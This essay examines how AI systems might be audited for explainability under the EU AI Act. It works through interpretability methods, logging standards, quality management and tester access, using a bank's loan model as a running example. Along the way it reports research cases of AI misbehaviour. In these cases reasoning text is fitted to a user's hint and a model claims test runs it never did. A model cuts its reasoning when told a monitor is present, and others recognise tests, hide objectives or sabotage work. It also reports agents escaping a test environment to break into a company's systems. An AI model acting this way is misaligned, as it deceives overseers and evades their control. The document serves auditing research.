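*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the output changed to "Sacramento".

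The researchers also examined how the model responded to a hint. It had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The reasoning text presented 0.8 as the computed cosine, but the graph showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, with no sign that it had calculated the cosine. When the user suggested a different result, the "cosine" changed to match. An inspector of the loan assistant would want this evidence, although the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find.

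Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues report that, without the correction terms, the best substitute for a small test model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. By a standard measure of reconstruction error, the features missed 11.5 percent of the signal in the small model and 21.7 percent in Haiku. Cutting one graph from 236 points to 55 to make it readable lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. That score measures how much of the influence passes through features rather than corrections.

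The method also does not explain how the model selects which parts of the text to use. It can show that the user's suggested answer affected the calculation, but not why the model used it.

### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a method that explains activations in ordinary prose instead of a list of features. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a short description. A second copy, cut off at the layer under study, is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate, and the finished systems recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

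An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the method helped researchers find the cause. Its descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was really Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies. In another test, they gave AI agents a model with a planted flaw, and the agents with access to the descriptions found the root cause more often than those using other tools.

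However, the training does not require descriptions to be true. Some mention people or facts that are not in the text the model was reading, such as a particular king when the passage named only the dynasty. The researchers therefore look for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more often correct, and confirm them by other means. In one check, they edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", then converted it back into an activation. This changed the model's rhyme about half the time.

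Anthropic now uses these methods in its published pre-release assessments. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it reported interpretability evidence that the model represented some destructive actions as transgressive while taking them. For Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator read the descriptions alongside transcripts that monitoring had flagged, and people reviewed the patterns it found. In one transcript, the model had rewritten a game's computer opponent and reported that a version "wins decisively" in test runs, but it had run no tests. The descriptions at that point referred to an invented experiment.

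An inspector could have caught this without examining the model's internals, because the model had no tool for running code. The analysis also used activations from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, not the version customers received. That matters little for a research finding, but a conformity assessment that did the same would be testing the wrong product.

### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists point to how quickly interpretability is improving. In March 2025, tracing one answer took experts and a complicated graph, and the method worked for a quarter of prompts on a small commercial model. Fourteen months later, researchers were reading plain-English descriptions of a flagship model's activations, and AI agents could do much of the reading. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as the main advance over earlier tools, whose outputs needed interpretation. The descriptions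 also became more informative with more training. If AI systems can do the work that made interpretability slow, a committee's decision to rule out internal evidence today may be outdated by the time its standard is published.

Sceptics reply that a readable explanation can still be false. They argue that a fluent description with a false detail is more dangerous than a graph nobody understands, and that using an AI investigator to interpret an AI verbaliser's output adds a second source of error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they have no ground truth against which to check their method's reports about a model's beliefs. They can only show that the reports vary as expected, for example that signs that the model suspects a test appear more often in tests than in real use.

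OpenAI's findings on reasoning text also support the sceptics. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) said that monitoring this text could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Nine months later, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to the system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. The company found Astra better behaved overall, but still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

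The evidence so far favours the optimists on whether tracing can help find faults in a model, and the sceptics on whether it can certify that a model has none. One lead that someone can confirm is enough to find a fault, but a certificate also has to cover the three-quarters of prompts on which the tracing showed nothing useful.

### Requiring disclosure

A standard could require suppliers to disclose how they produce explanations, but a supplier could meet that requirement with a worthless method, as with clause (b) for the loan model.

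A narrower duty would be more useful. It could require suppliers to state whether the text they present as reasoning is the original, a summary or an account written after the decision, and to keep the original for inspectors. An inspector could then compare the versions and catch a false statement. The results on the 12 open-weight models suggest that inspectors would learn much more from the original than from the answer. The duty would not establish that the original is faithful, but it would still apply to new generations of models because it sets no score.

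### Requiring a minimum score on a hint test

A minimum score looks more like a product requirement, but whether a model passed could depend on the choice of hints. In the 2025 results, R1 averaged 39 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 percent, but on the class of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude scored 41 percent and R1 19 percent. With a pass mark of 30 percent, only R1 would pass on the average and only Claude would pass on that class of hints. The committee would have to specify the hints, the judge and the number of runs before two inspectors could expect to reach the same verdict. If it published the hints, suppliers could train their models to mention them.

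Scoring only the cases in which the model followed the hint can also favor a model that misleads readers more often. Suppose that, in 1,000 hinted cases, model A follows the hint 200 times and mentions it in 180 of those cases, while model B follows it 10 times and mentions it in 5. With a pass mark of 80 percent, A would pass with 90 percent and B would fail with 50 percent, even though A misled its reader 20 times and B only 5 times. The committee should count the cases in which a model follows the hint without mentioning it as a share of all hinted cases, which gives 2 percent for A and 0.5 percent for B.

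A supplier could also raise its score by making the model report hints in every case. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), which covered 9,154 trials on 11 models, found that telling models to report hints produced a false positive rate of 68.2 percent. A refusal letter that listed every conceivable influence would score well on a test that counted only omissions. The inspector therefore also needs files without hints, and the standard needs a limit on false reports.

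I doubt that any fixed threshold would last. In system cards for some later Claude models, Anthropic wrote that the hint test was no longer informative because the models rarely used the hints. Reruns in 2026 found that the models still used them, though less often when the hint was wrong. A pass mark based on the open-weight results of early 2026 might be too easy for one new model and too hard for another. Any legal pass mark would also push suppliers to train the reasoning text to look right to the judge, which would make it less useful as evidence. Dhoot suggests that the way companies trained models led them to write down influences they could have left out, and that this habit could disappear if training worked against monitors.

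A declared score would avoid some of these problems. The supplier of the loan assistant would state the highest rate of silent influence on loan applications, and the inspector would test that claim by planting cues she chose in a sample of real files. She might change the neighbourhood or add a note saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. Unlike exam questions, this test would be relevant to applicants, and the supplier would have to make a new declaration for each new model. The test still wouldn't reveal the influence of cues the inspector didn't plant.

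### Requiring internal evidence for named properties

A general duty to explain the model's internal workings would fail immediately, because the tracing methods account for so little of them. A committee could instead specify one property, for example that the assistant does not use an applicant's gender in its recommendations.

A linear probe is the most testable form of internal evidence. The inspector trains it on files where she knows the applicant's gender, tests it on others, and reports its error rate. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about gender. To find out whether the model uses that information, she has to suppress it inside the network and see whether the recommendations change. If they don't, the model may still hold the information in another form that she missed.

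Test results are also hard to reproduce. Anthropic released software that outsiders can use to trace popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released natural language autoencoders for some of them. For a closed model, an inspector would need the parameters, which the supplier of the loan assistant may not have if it rents the model from another company. Each new model also needs a newly trained autoencoder, so a threshold set for one tool and one model would not carry over to the next. The autoencoder's descriptions also vary from run to run because the verbaliser's word choice is partly random.

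Editing the input is a simpler way to test for many named properties than examining the model's internals. The inspector can change the applicant's first name and pronouns in the emails and compare the refusals. Internal evidence helps most when the inspector doesn't know what to edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions reveal traits a model has inferred from context, such as gender or occupation. If the descriptions for a refused applicant kept mentioning her religion, the inspector would know to remove mentions of her church from the emails and run the file again. A standard could require suppliers and authorities to confirm an internal finding by editing the file before they rely on it.

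## Auditing through records: logs, documentation and management systems

An inspector who wants to rerun a refused applicant's file needs the file as the model received it and the model version that scored it. If the bank is missing either, she cannot carry out even the simplest test of an explanation. Good records also let her check many things unrelated to explanations.

### Auditable without being explainable

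A system is auditable if an independent party can assess it against stated criteria. SC 42, which is preparing a standard on AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970), emphasizes evidence. The draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated in November 2025 defines auditability as the capability of "collecting and making available necessary evidential information" for an audit. SC 42 took this definition, which doesn't mention reasons, from a cloud computing vocabulary and replaced "cloud service" with "AI system".

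An inspector can establish what the loan model did, when, and under whose authority, even if nobody can say why it scored the applicant as it did. Similarly, an accountant can establish that a payment left the company on 3 March and that the finance director approved it, without knowing why it was made. Conversely, anyone can understand the old handbook's 40 percent rule, but if the bank throws away its files, nobody can check whether the staff applied it.

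Even perfect logs wouldn't let an inspector reach a verdict under a clause as vague as "Explanations shall be meaningful".

### Article 12 and the biometric exception

Article 12 of the AI Act gives little detail on what to record. Its text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The duty applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as machinery from August 2028.

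The article lists specific items only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, gives the minimum:

- the start and end time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

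This requirement is technically enforceable. An inspector can put ten volunteers in the database, walk them past the camera and check the log for the four items. If any item is missing, the system fails, and a second inspector would reach the same verdict. However, the list covers only inputs that produced a match, so an inspector can tell from the log how often officers rejected a match, but not how many wanted people the system failed to recognise. Recording every passer-by would close this gap but greatly reduce privacy.

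The Act also requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a copy of the provision published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Deployers have a matching duty, and each side keeps only the logs under its control, as the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen points out. If the bank runs the model on its own computers, the supplier may have no logs. Six months is also short for an applicant who suspects discrimination, because showing a pattern may take several years of logged refusals. By then the bank could have lawfully deleted most of those logs, unless financial services law requires it to keep them longer.

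### What the two logging standards add

Two standards are supposed to fill in the rest of Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical base for logging worldwide, and that prEN 18229-1 builds on it and maps the result to the AI Act. Neither standard is finished. By early June 2026, the international one had reached its final draft, and the European one had gone out for public enquiry on 28 May. The iTeh catalogue lists expected European publication dates in May and June 2027, which would leave the Commission about six months to assess and cite prEN 18229-1 before Article 12 applies to credit scoring.

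In the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry typically contains a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data and perhaps a severity level. Three kinds of event can trigger an entry: ordinary operation (a user's request or an unusual input), automated monitoring (signs of bias, or of the model drifting from its earlier performance) and human oversight (an officer overriding a recommendation).

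Apart from this, the supplier must choose which events to log on the basis of risk and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This is a process requirement, so an inspector can find the justification weak but has no list of these events to check the log against. The drafters left the choice open because, as they write in the introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". Even timestamps are only recommended. The draft says that entries "should" have one, and uses "shall" only for its accuracy.

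Another possible weakness is that the required logs focus on errors. In VDE's summary, most of the information they must capture concerns errors: codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery. Such a log would help an engineer find a fault, but it might contain nothing about an applicant whom a model marked down for moving house, because the model had not malfunctioned.

The draft of prEN 18229-1 that CEN-CENELEC submitted for enquiry in May defines traceability, for Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft also defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, so a missing human review could count as one. This is useful because an ordinary log doesn't record things that didn't happen.

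The supplier has to choose a level of traceability by answering questions about the hazardous situations it has identified, including whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the supplier must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could be far longer than six months. A refused loan could be judged either way, because the applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy but is free to apply again. Two suppliers of nearly identical models could therefore answer differently in good faith and keep their logs for different periods.

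Both drafts also cover log protection. ISO/IEC 24970 requires the organisation to identify what it needs to keep its logs intact and confidential. According to VDE, outsiders may have access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them later. This restriction matters more to a consumer group's expert than to an authority, which has its own legal powers.

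A common way to protect a log is to give each entry a short code computed from that entry and the code before it. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recompute every later code. If the bank also deposits the latest code with an outsider each night, it can't alter earlier entries without the outsider noticing. The codes don't reveal events that the bank never recorded.

### One refusal in the log

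Suppose the bank's log for 14 March 2028 contains these entries about the applicant who scored 560. The figures are invented.

| Time | Source | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07 | Loan model, version 4.2 | Score | Income 31,000 euros; debts 14,000 euros; credit history 14 months; address changed 2 months ago; score 560 |
| 10:42:08 | Decision rule | Recommendation | Minimum score 600; refuse |
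| 10:44:10 | Officer 117 | File opened | |
| 10:44:31 | Officer 117 | Refusal confirmed | No override |
| 10:45:02 | Letter program | Letter sent | Reasons: short credit history, high debts |

An inspector can use this record to see which version of the model was running and compare it with the version the supplier assessed. If the applicant really owes 4,000 euros, the inspector has found an error that the applicant can get corrected. The record also shows that the bank applied the minimum score it had announced, and that a named officer took responsibility for the refusal 21 seconds after opening the file. One quick confirmation proves little, but if the same officer confirmed 300 refusals in a row at that speed, the bank would struggle to argue that a person was overseeing the model.

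The log doesn't explain the score. It records the change of address as an input but doesn't show that this caused the largest deduction, so nothing in it contradicts the letter. It also doesn't show whether the officer thought about the case or merely clicked, or whether the bank treated similar applicants better. Several thousand entries would allow a comparison between applicants if the bank could lawfully link them to the characteristics in question.

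If the supplier has archived version 4.2, however, the inspector can load the logged inputs, remove the change of address and run the model again. The score rises to 605 and the application succeeds. The log does not contain the reasons for the original decision, but it preserves the information she needs to investigate them by testing.

This is harder for the assistant built on a language model. The bank would have to save its own instructions, the emails, the web pages the assistant found and the results of every tool it used. That takes storage and creates a large file of sensitive personal data, which data protection law discourages. The log might also contain the assistant's reasoning text. An auditor could use the log to prove that the assistant produced that text at 10:42, but not that the text includes the influences that mattered, because the hint experiments showed that it can leave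 them out.

### Auditing the organisation

Whereas logs cover a system, a management system standard covers the organisation behind it: who is responsible for what, which procedures they follow, and how they find and correct mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international management system standard for AI. An organisation that adopts it sets a policy, assesses risks and effects on people, selects controls from an annex, audits itself and fixes the problems it finds. It can then pay a certification body to check this work and issue a certificate. Since 2025, certification bodies have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. It supplements the general rules for certifying management systems with requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors need to know.

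A certificate shows a customer that auditors found the firm's management system working, but not that any particular loan model treats applicants correctly.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. They need written procedures, including ones for complying with the Act, designing and testing their systems, managing data and risk, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. A bank that builds its own model can meet much of this by following the governance rules in financial services law, but not the parts on risk, monitoring and incidents.

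The European Commission's AI Office indicated as early as May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission's two objections concerned the meaning of risk and the standard's overall objective. Many companies had already started on the standard, which looked like an obvious way to satisfy Article 17.

ISO's management standards and the AI Act both use the word "risk" constantly, so it is easy to miss that they define it differently. In the ISO standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and an organisation manages it in pursuit of its own objectives. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Suppose the loan model refuses 200 creditworthy people a year, and the bank would have earned 500 euros from each. The bank loses 100,000 euros a year. If a better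 model costs 300,000 euros a year, keeping the current one is sensible risk management from the bank's point of view. Under the Act, the relevant harm is the harm to the 200 people. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess effects on individuals, but leaves it considerable room to decide what to do about the result.

ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly while pursuing its goals, whereas Article 17 of the EU AI Act is meant to make a provider's products comply with the law. BSI (2026) compared the two in a webinar and found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on a strategy for conformity assessment, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. It did find matches in some areas, such as data management, but there the organisation could choose which controls to apply.

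ISO/IEC 42001 has since also become a European Standard. CEN's *Information technology* (2026) lists the Slovenian edition, published in May 2026. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise that it follows the European Standard on AI management, but doing so gives it no presumption of conformity.

### What EN 18286 asks a supplier to do

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for Article 17 instead, and the standard gained legal effect through its citation in October 2026. In the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements and distinguishes this from ISO 9001, the general quality standard, where quality includes what customers expect. This is an improvement for a loan model because the supplier's customer is the bank, which might be happy with a model that treats applicants badly.

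For each of the Act's requirements, including transparency and human oversight, the supplier can follow a cited harmonised standard, the Commission's common specifications, another standard or a solution of its own. If it chooses either of the last two, it must document and justify its measures and provide objective evidence that they meet the requirement. No cited standard on transparency exists yet, so the supplier of the loan model has to provide that evidence itself. An auditor can fail a supplier that has none. But if the supplier offers a survey in which loan officers said they found the explanations helpful, EN 18286 provides no test for whether the survey is good enough.

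### Paperwork or proof?

The main argument for records is that auditors can check them now, for any kind of model, however poorly it is understood. The consumer group ANEC, which might not be expected to favour industry-led standards, contributed to EN 18286 and welcomed it for "translating legal requirements into practical processes which can be verified", as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports. Other industries have relied on management systems for decades. Makers of medical devices commonly follow ISO 13485, and under the draft of EN 18286 they are to fit the new requirements into their existing processes.

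Critics object that auditors end up certifying documents. The October 2025 draft partly supports this objection. It says that the documentation of the quality management system must be written for auditors and must not be specific to a particular AI system, and it counts document review as one form of verification. Other clauses weaken the objection because they cover testing, product documentation and monitoring for individual systems. Still, a supplier could follow every procedure and approve bad explanations each time.

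Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company with a certified quality system, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. TÜV Rheinland, the German body that certified the system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law had not generally required it to do either, unless there were signs that something was wrong. EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers.

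One scandal doesn't show that certification is useless on average. In a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared those that adopted ISO 9001 with a matched control group of equal size. The adopters survived longer and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. In a 2005 study of more than 3,000 American industrial facilities, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others. Both studies tried to correct for the possibility that well-run firms are more likely to seek certification, but they probably couldn't do so completely.

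These results suggest that certification has modest benefits, but they are only weak evidence about explainability. Researchers could count injuries and emissions at firms with and without certificates. To find out whether certified AI suppliers give better explanations, they would need a comparable measure, such as how often making the change stated in a refusal letter reverses the decision. ISO/IEC 42001 is also only three years old, and the rules for its certifiers are newer, so there is little track record to study.

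The implant case also contains an argument in favour of records. A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that the company's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it wasn't using the approved silicone. An auditor learns most from a record when she can compare it with something the firm does not control. For the loan model, a committee could write:

> The system shall log the inputs, model version and score for each decision. Rerunning the archived version on the logged inputs shall reproduce the logged score.

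An ordinary scoring model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so an inspector who reruns 100 entries should find no mismatches. The clause would need a looser, statistical version for language models. It would catch a bank that had tampered with the scores, but not one that had altered the inputs and rerun the model before writing the log. To catch that, the inspector could compare the logged inputs with application forms that applicants had kept. She could also ask the credit agency how many enquiries the bank had made. If the agency counted 10,000 enquiries and the log held 9,400 decisions, some of the missing 600 might be withdrawn applications, but the bank would have to show which.

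## Auditing through tests: access, sampling and proof

An inspector with the logged inputs and the archived model can rerun any decision she likes. Most outside testers have much less to work with. A consumer group may only be able to send the bank applications and see what comes back, and a supplier may let a hired auditor query the model for a few days without showing her how it works. Auditors of AI also lack the standard tools and metrics that financial auditors have, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?*

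### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access, which would mean the following for the loan assistant built on a language model.

| Access | What the tester gets | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Answers to inputs she chooses | Edit an applicant's file and compare the recommendations |
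| Partial internals (grey-box) | Some internal values, such as the probability of each next word | Notice that an edit makes refusal likelier even if the recommendation stays the same |
| Full internals (white-box) | All parameters and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Search for failures systematically and test what the model represents |
| Development records (outside-the-box) | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Trace a bias to the past loans the model learned from |

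White-box access includes everything in the two rows above it. Development records are separate, so a tester could have the training data without being able to run the model.

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are not enough for an audit, mainly because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Suppose the assistant approves any application that contains a certain nonsense phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could work for years without finding it. She also can't test the parts of the system separately. If a filter deletes every mention of religion from the letters, she can't tell whether the model behind it still takes religion into account. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct those answers and leave the flaw in place.

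With full access, she can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move the output, and follow them towards a failure instead of guessing. She can retrain the model briefly, which may bring back behaviour that the developer had only suppressed. She can also collect evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues take the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably can't adjust its answers to the user's views. Outputs could only supply examples in which it happened not to. (The classifier may simply be too weak, so this is still not proof.)

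Another objection is that black-box explanation methods often fail to identify causes. This objection is weaker for scoring models, because an inspector can rerun the model to check whether a stated change to the input alters the score as claimed.

### Replies to the argument

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends output-only access as the minimum that every auditor should have. Tests that use only outputs work on any kind of model, expose fewer trade secrets and measure how the system behaves. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a minimum need not be enough for every purpose.

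Two experiments from November 2026 help show which purposes it is enough for. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict outcomes after a stroke and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited every copy three times using only the model's predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and the only flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. However, the flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A short purpose-written program found all 24. The language model also reported many other problems, and 60 percent of those that Liu and Yang could check failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these were real but small, while 15 percent of all the checkable reports described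 something they could not find in the model.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and the auditor's size. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

- *Fairness*: the auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. Seeing inside the model reduced its error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger auditor reduced it by up to 0.10. The gap is a property of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the answer.
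- *Manipulation*: the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions scored 0.5 however many queries they made. With full internals they averaged roughly 0.7.
- *Lies*: the auditor judged whether a language model's reply was a lie. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer it scored 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no internals. But on kinds of lie it had not trained on, even the best-equipped auditor fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

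A standard could therefore set a tester's access according to the question she is trying to answer. To compare approval rates, she needs a large number of files more than she needs the model's parameters. If she suspects the supplier is cheating, the outputs may be worthless as evidence.

### What testers get in practice

Developers' own teams may have full access to a model, while outside researchers often work from its outputs, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that outside access to the most advanced models is at the developer's discretion. Outside evaluators' time is also limited. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and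 colleagues, 2026).

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access, a word that would fail the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards. Charnock and colleagues propose replacing it with three levels of access: outputs with minimal information, partial internals with substantial information, and full internals with comprehensive information. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models with a step change in capabilities.

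Even a serious incident may not lead to more access. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

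Companies have reason to be cautious, because an auditor with a copy of the parameters could leak them. Casper and colleagues answer that developers can keep the parameters on their own servers and run the auditor's analyses there, or let the auditor work in a secure room, much as nuclear facilities host international inspectors.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a standard says that fewer than 1 in 1,000 refusal letters may state a false reason. An inspector checks n letters and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the number of clean tests she needs:

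n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a system passes n tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the auditor needs about 4,750 tests in total to support the same conclusion.

For a scoring model, 3,000 reruns take almost no computing. If a person must spend ten minutes judging each letter, they take 500 hours.

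The rule can also reject suppliers that meet the limit. A supplier whose true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. The committee could allow a few failures in a larger sample, which costs more, or accept that only suppliers well below the limit will usually pass.

Comparisons between groups need even more data. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a warning sign, and New York City's law on hiring software makes auditors calculate such ratios. Suppose a standard set 0.8 as a floor for loans, and the bank approved 100 of 200 applicants in one group (50 percent) and 84 of 200 in another (42 percent). The ratio is 0.84. Its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

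√[(1 − 0.50)/100 + (1 − 0.42)/84] ≈ 0.109

and the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.84 × e^(−1.96 × 0.109) to 0.84 × e^(1.96 × 0.109), or roughly 0.68 to 1.04. The data fit a bank well below the floor and a bank that treats both groups equally. With the same approval rates, the inspector would need about 3,850 applicants per group before the interval cleared 0.8.

The committee has to decide who bears this uncertainty. If the observed ratio only has to reach 0.8, the bank passes, but a bank whose true ratio was exactly 0.8 would also pass about half the time by luck. If the bank has to show with 95 percent confidence that its ratio is above 0.8, it fails. Even a bank that approved exactly half of each group would fail that test with 150 applicants per group. A standard that sets the floor without also setting the sample size and the burden of proof lets two inspectors reach opposite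 verdicts on the same figures.

### Independence and real use

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, so that the result of one test gives no information about the next. An inspector might reach 3,000 tests by rewording each of 100 files 30 times. If all 30 versions of a file always succeed or fail together, she has really run 100 tests, and a clean result only puts the failure rate below 3 percent. In general, N tests made up of groups of m are worth about

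N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ measures how closely the results within a group agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always. With ρ at just 0.1, her 3,000 tests are worth about 770. Liu and Yang made this correction. The three runs on each of their models always agreed, so they counted 72 runs as 24, and the 95 percent interval for the success rate became 80 to 99 percent. Without the correction it would have been 88 to 99 percent.

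The calculations also assume that the inspector draws cases at random from those the rule covers. If she samples last year's applications, the failure rate she finds may no longer hold once the bank starts advertising to students. A random sample of honest files won't show what happens when an applicant hides instructions for the assistant in an email.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which can invalidate the measurement. If a model recognises a test, a certificate based on it covers only the model's behaviour under test. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because they have the same defect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Testing on lightly edited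 real files reduces the problem, as it does with the classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Sampling measures how often a known kind of failure occurs. Researchers plant a failure to test whether auditors can discover it when nobody has described it to them.

Anthropic published an exercise of this kind in March 2025. Researchers trained a language model to do whatever would score highly with the programs that grade answers during training, whether or not users wanted it, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

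This result supports Casper and colleagues, but the only team limited to queries lacked both the parameters and the training data, so the exercise can't show which of the two mattered. In a July 2025 follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded 42 percent of the time. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to success, which suggests that access to the parameters and access to the training data had both helped the human teams. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agents, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

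The 2026 work suggests that internal access helps in fewer cases than it had seemed to. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country's interests, and had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools, with ten guesses per attempt. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. In that tool, a second language model wrote many varied passages for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on the models trained most strongly not to confess. The agent, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, often ignored good evidence or followed false leads, and a stronger investigator might make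 better use of the same tools. *How to train your model organism* found similarly mixed results in October with models that had planted medical biases. All three internal methods helped auditors find biases about race, but one made biases about age harder to find.

"Outputs only" also covers more than one kind of access. The winning tool let the agent make the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which a customer using a bank's chat window cannot do. A standard that required black-box access for auditors would have to specify which controls that access includes.

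Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They prepared five versions of Claude and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who had not been told which versions were saboteurs classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its own report. Summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence was lost when the agent averaged its scores over thousands of conversations. A certificate that required only a good average score could miss sabotage for the same reason.

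An audit that finds no flaws is hard to interpret unless readers know how often the auditor detects flaws that exist. A standard could require auditors to search for planted flaws before the real audit and publish how many they found, much as testing laboratories analyse samples whose contents someone else knows.

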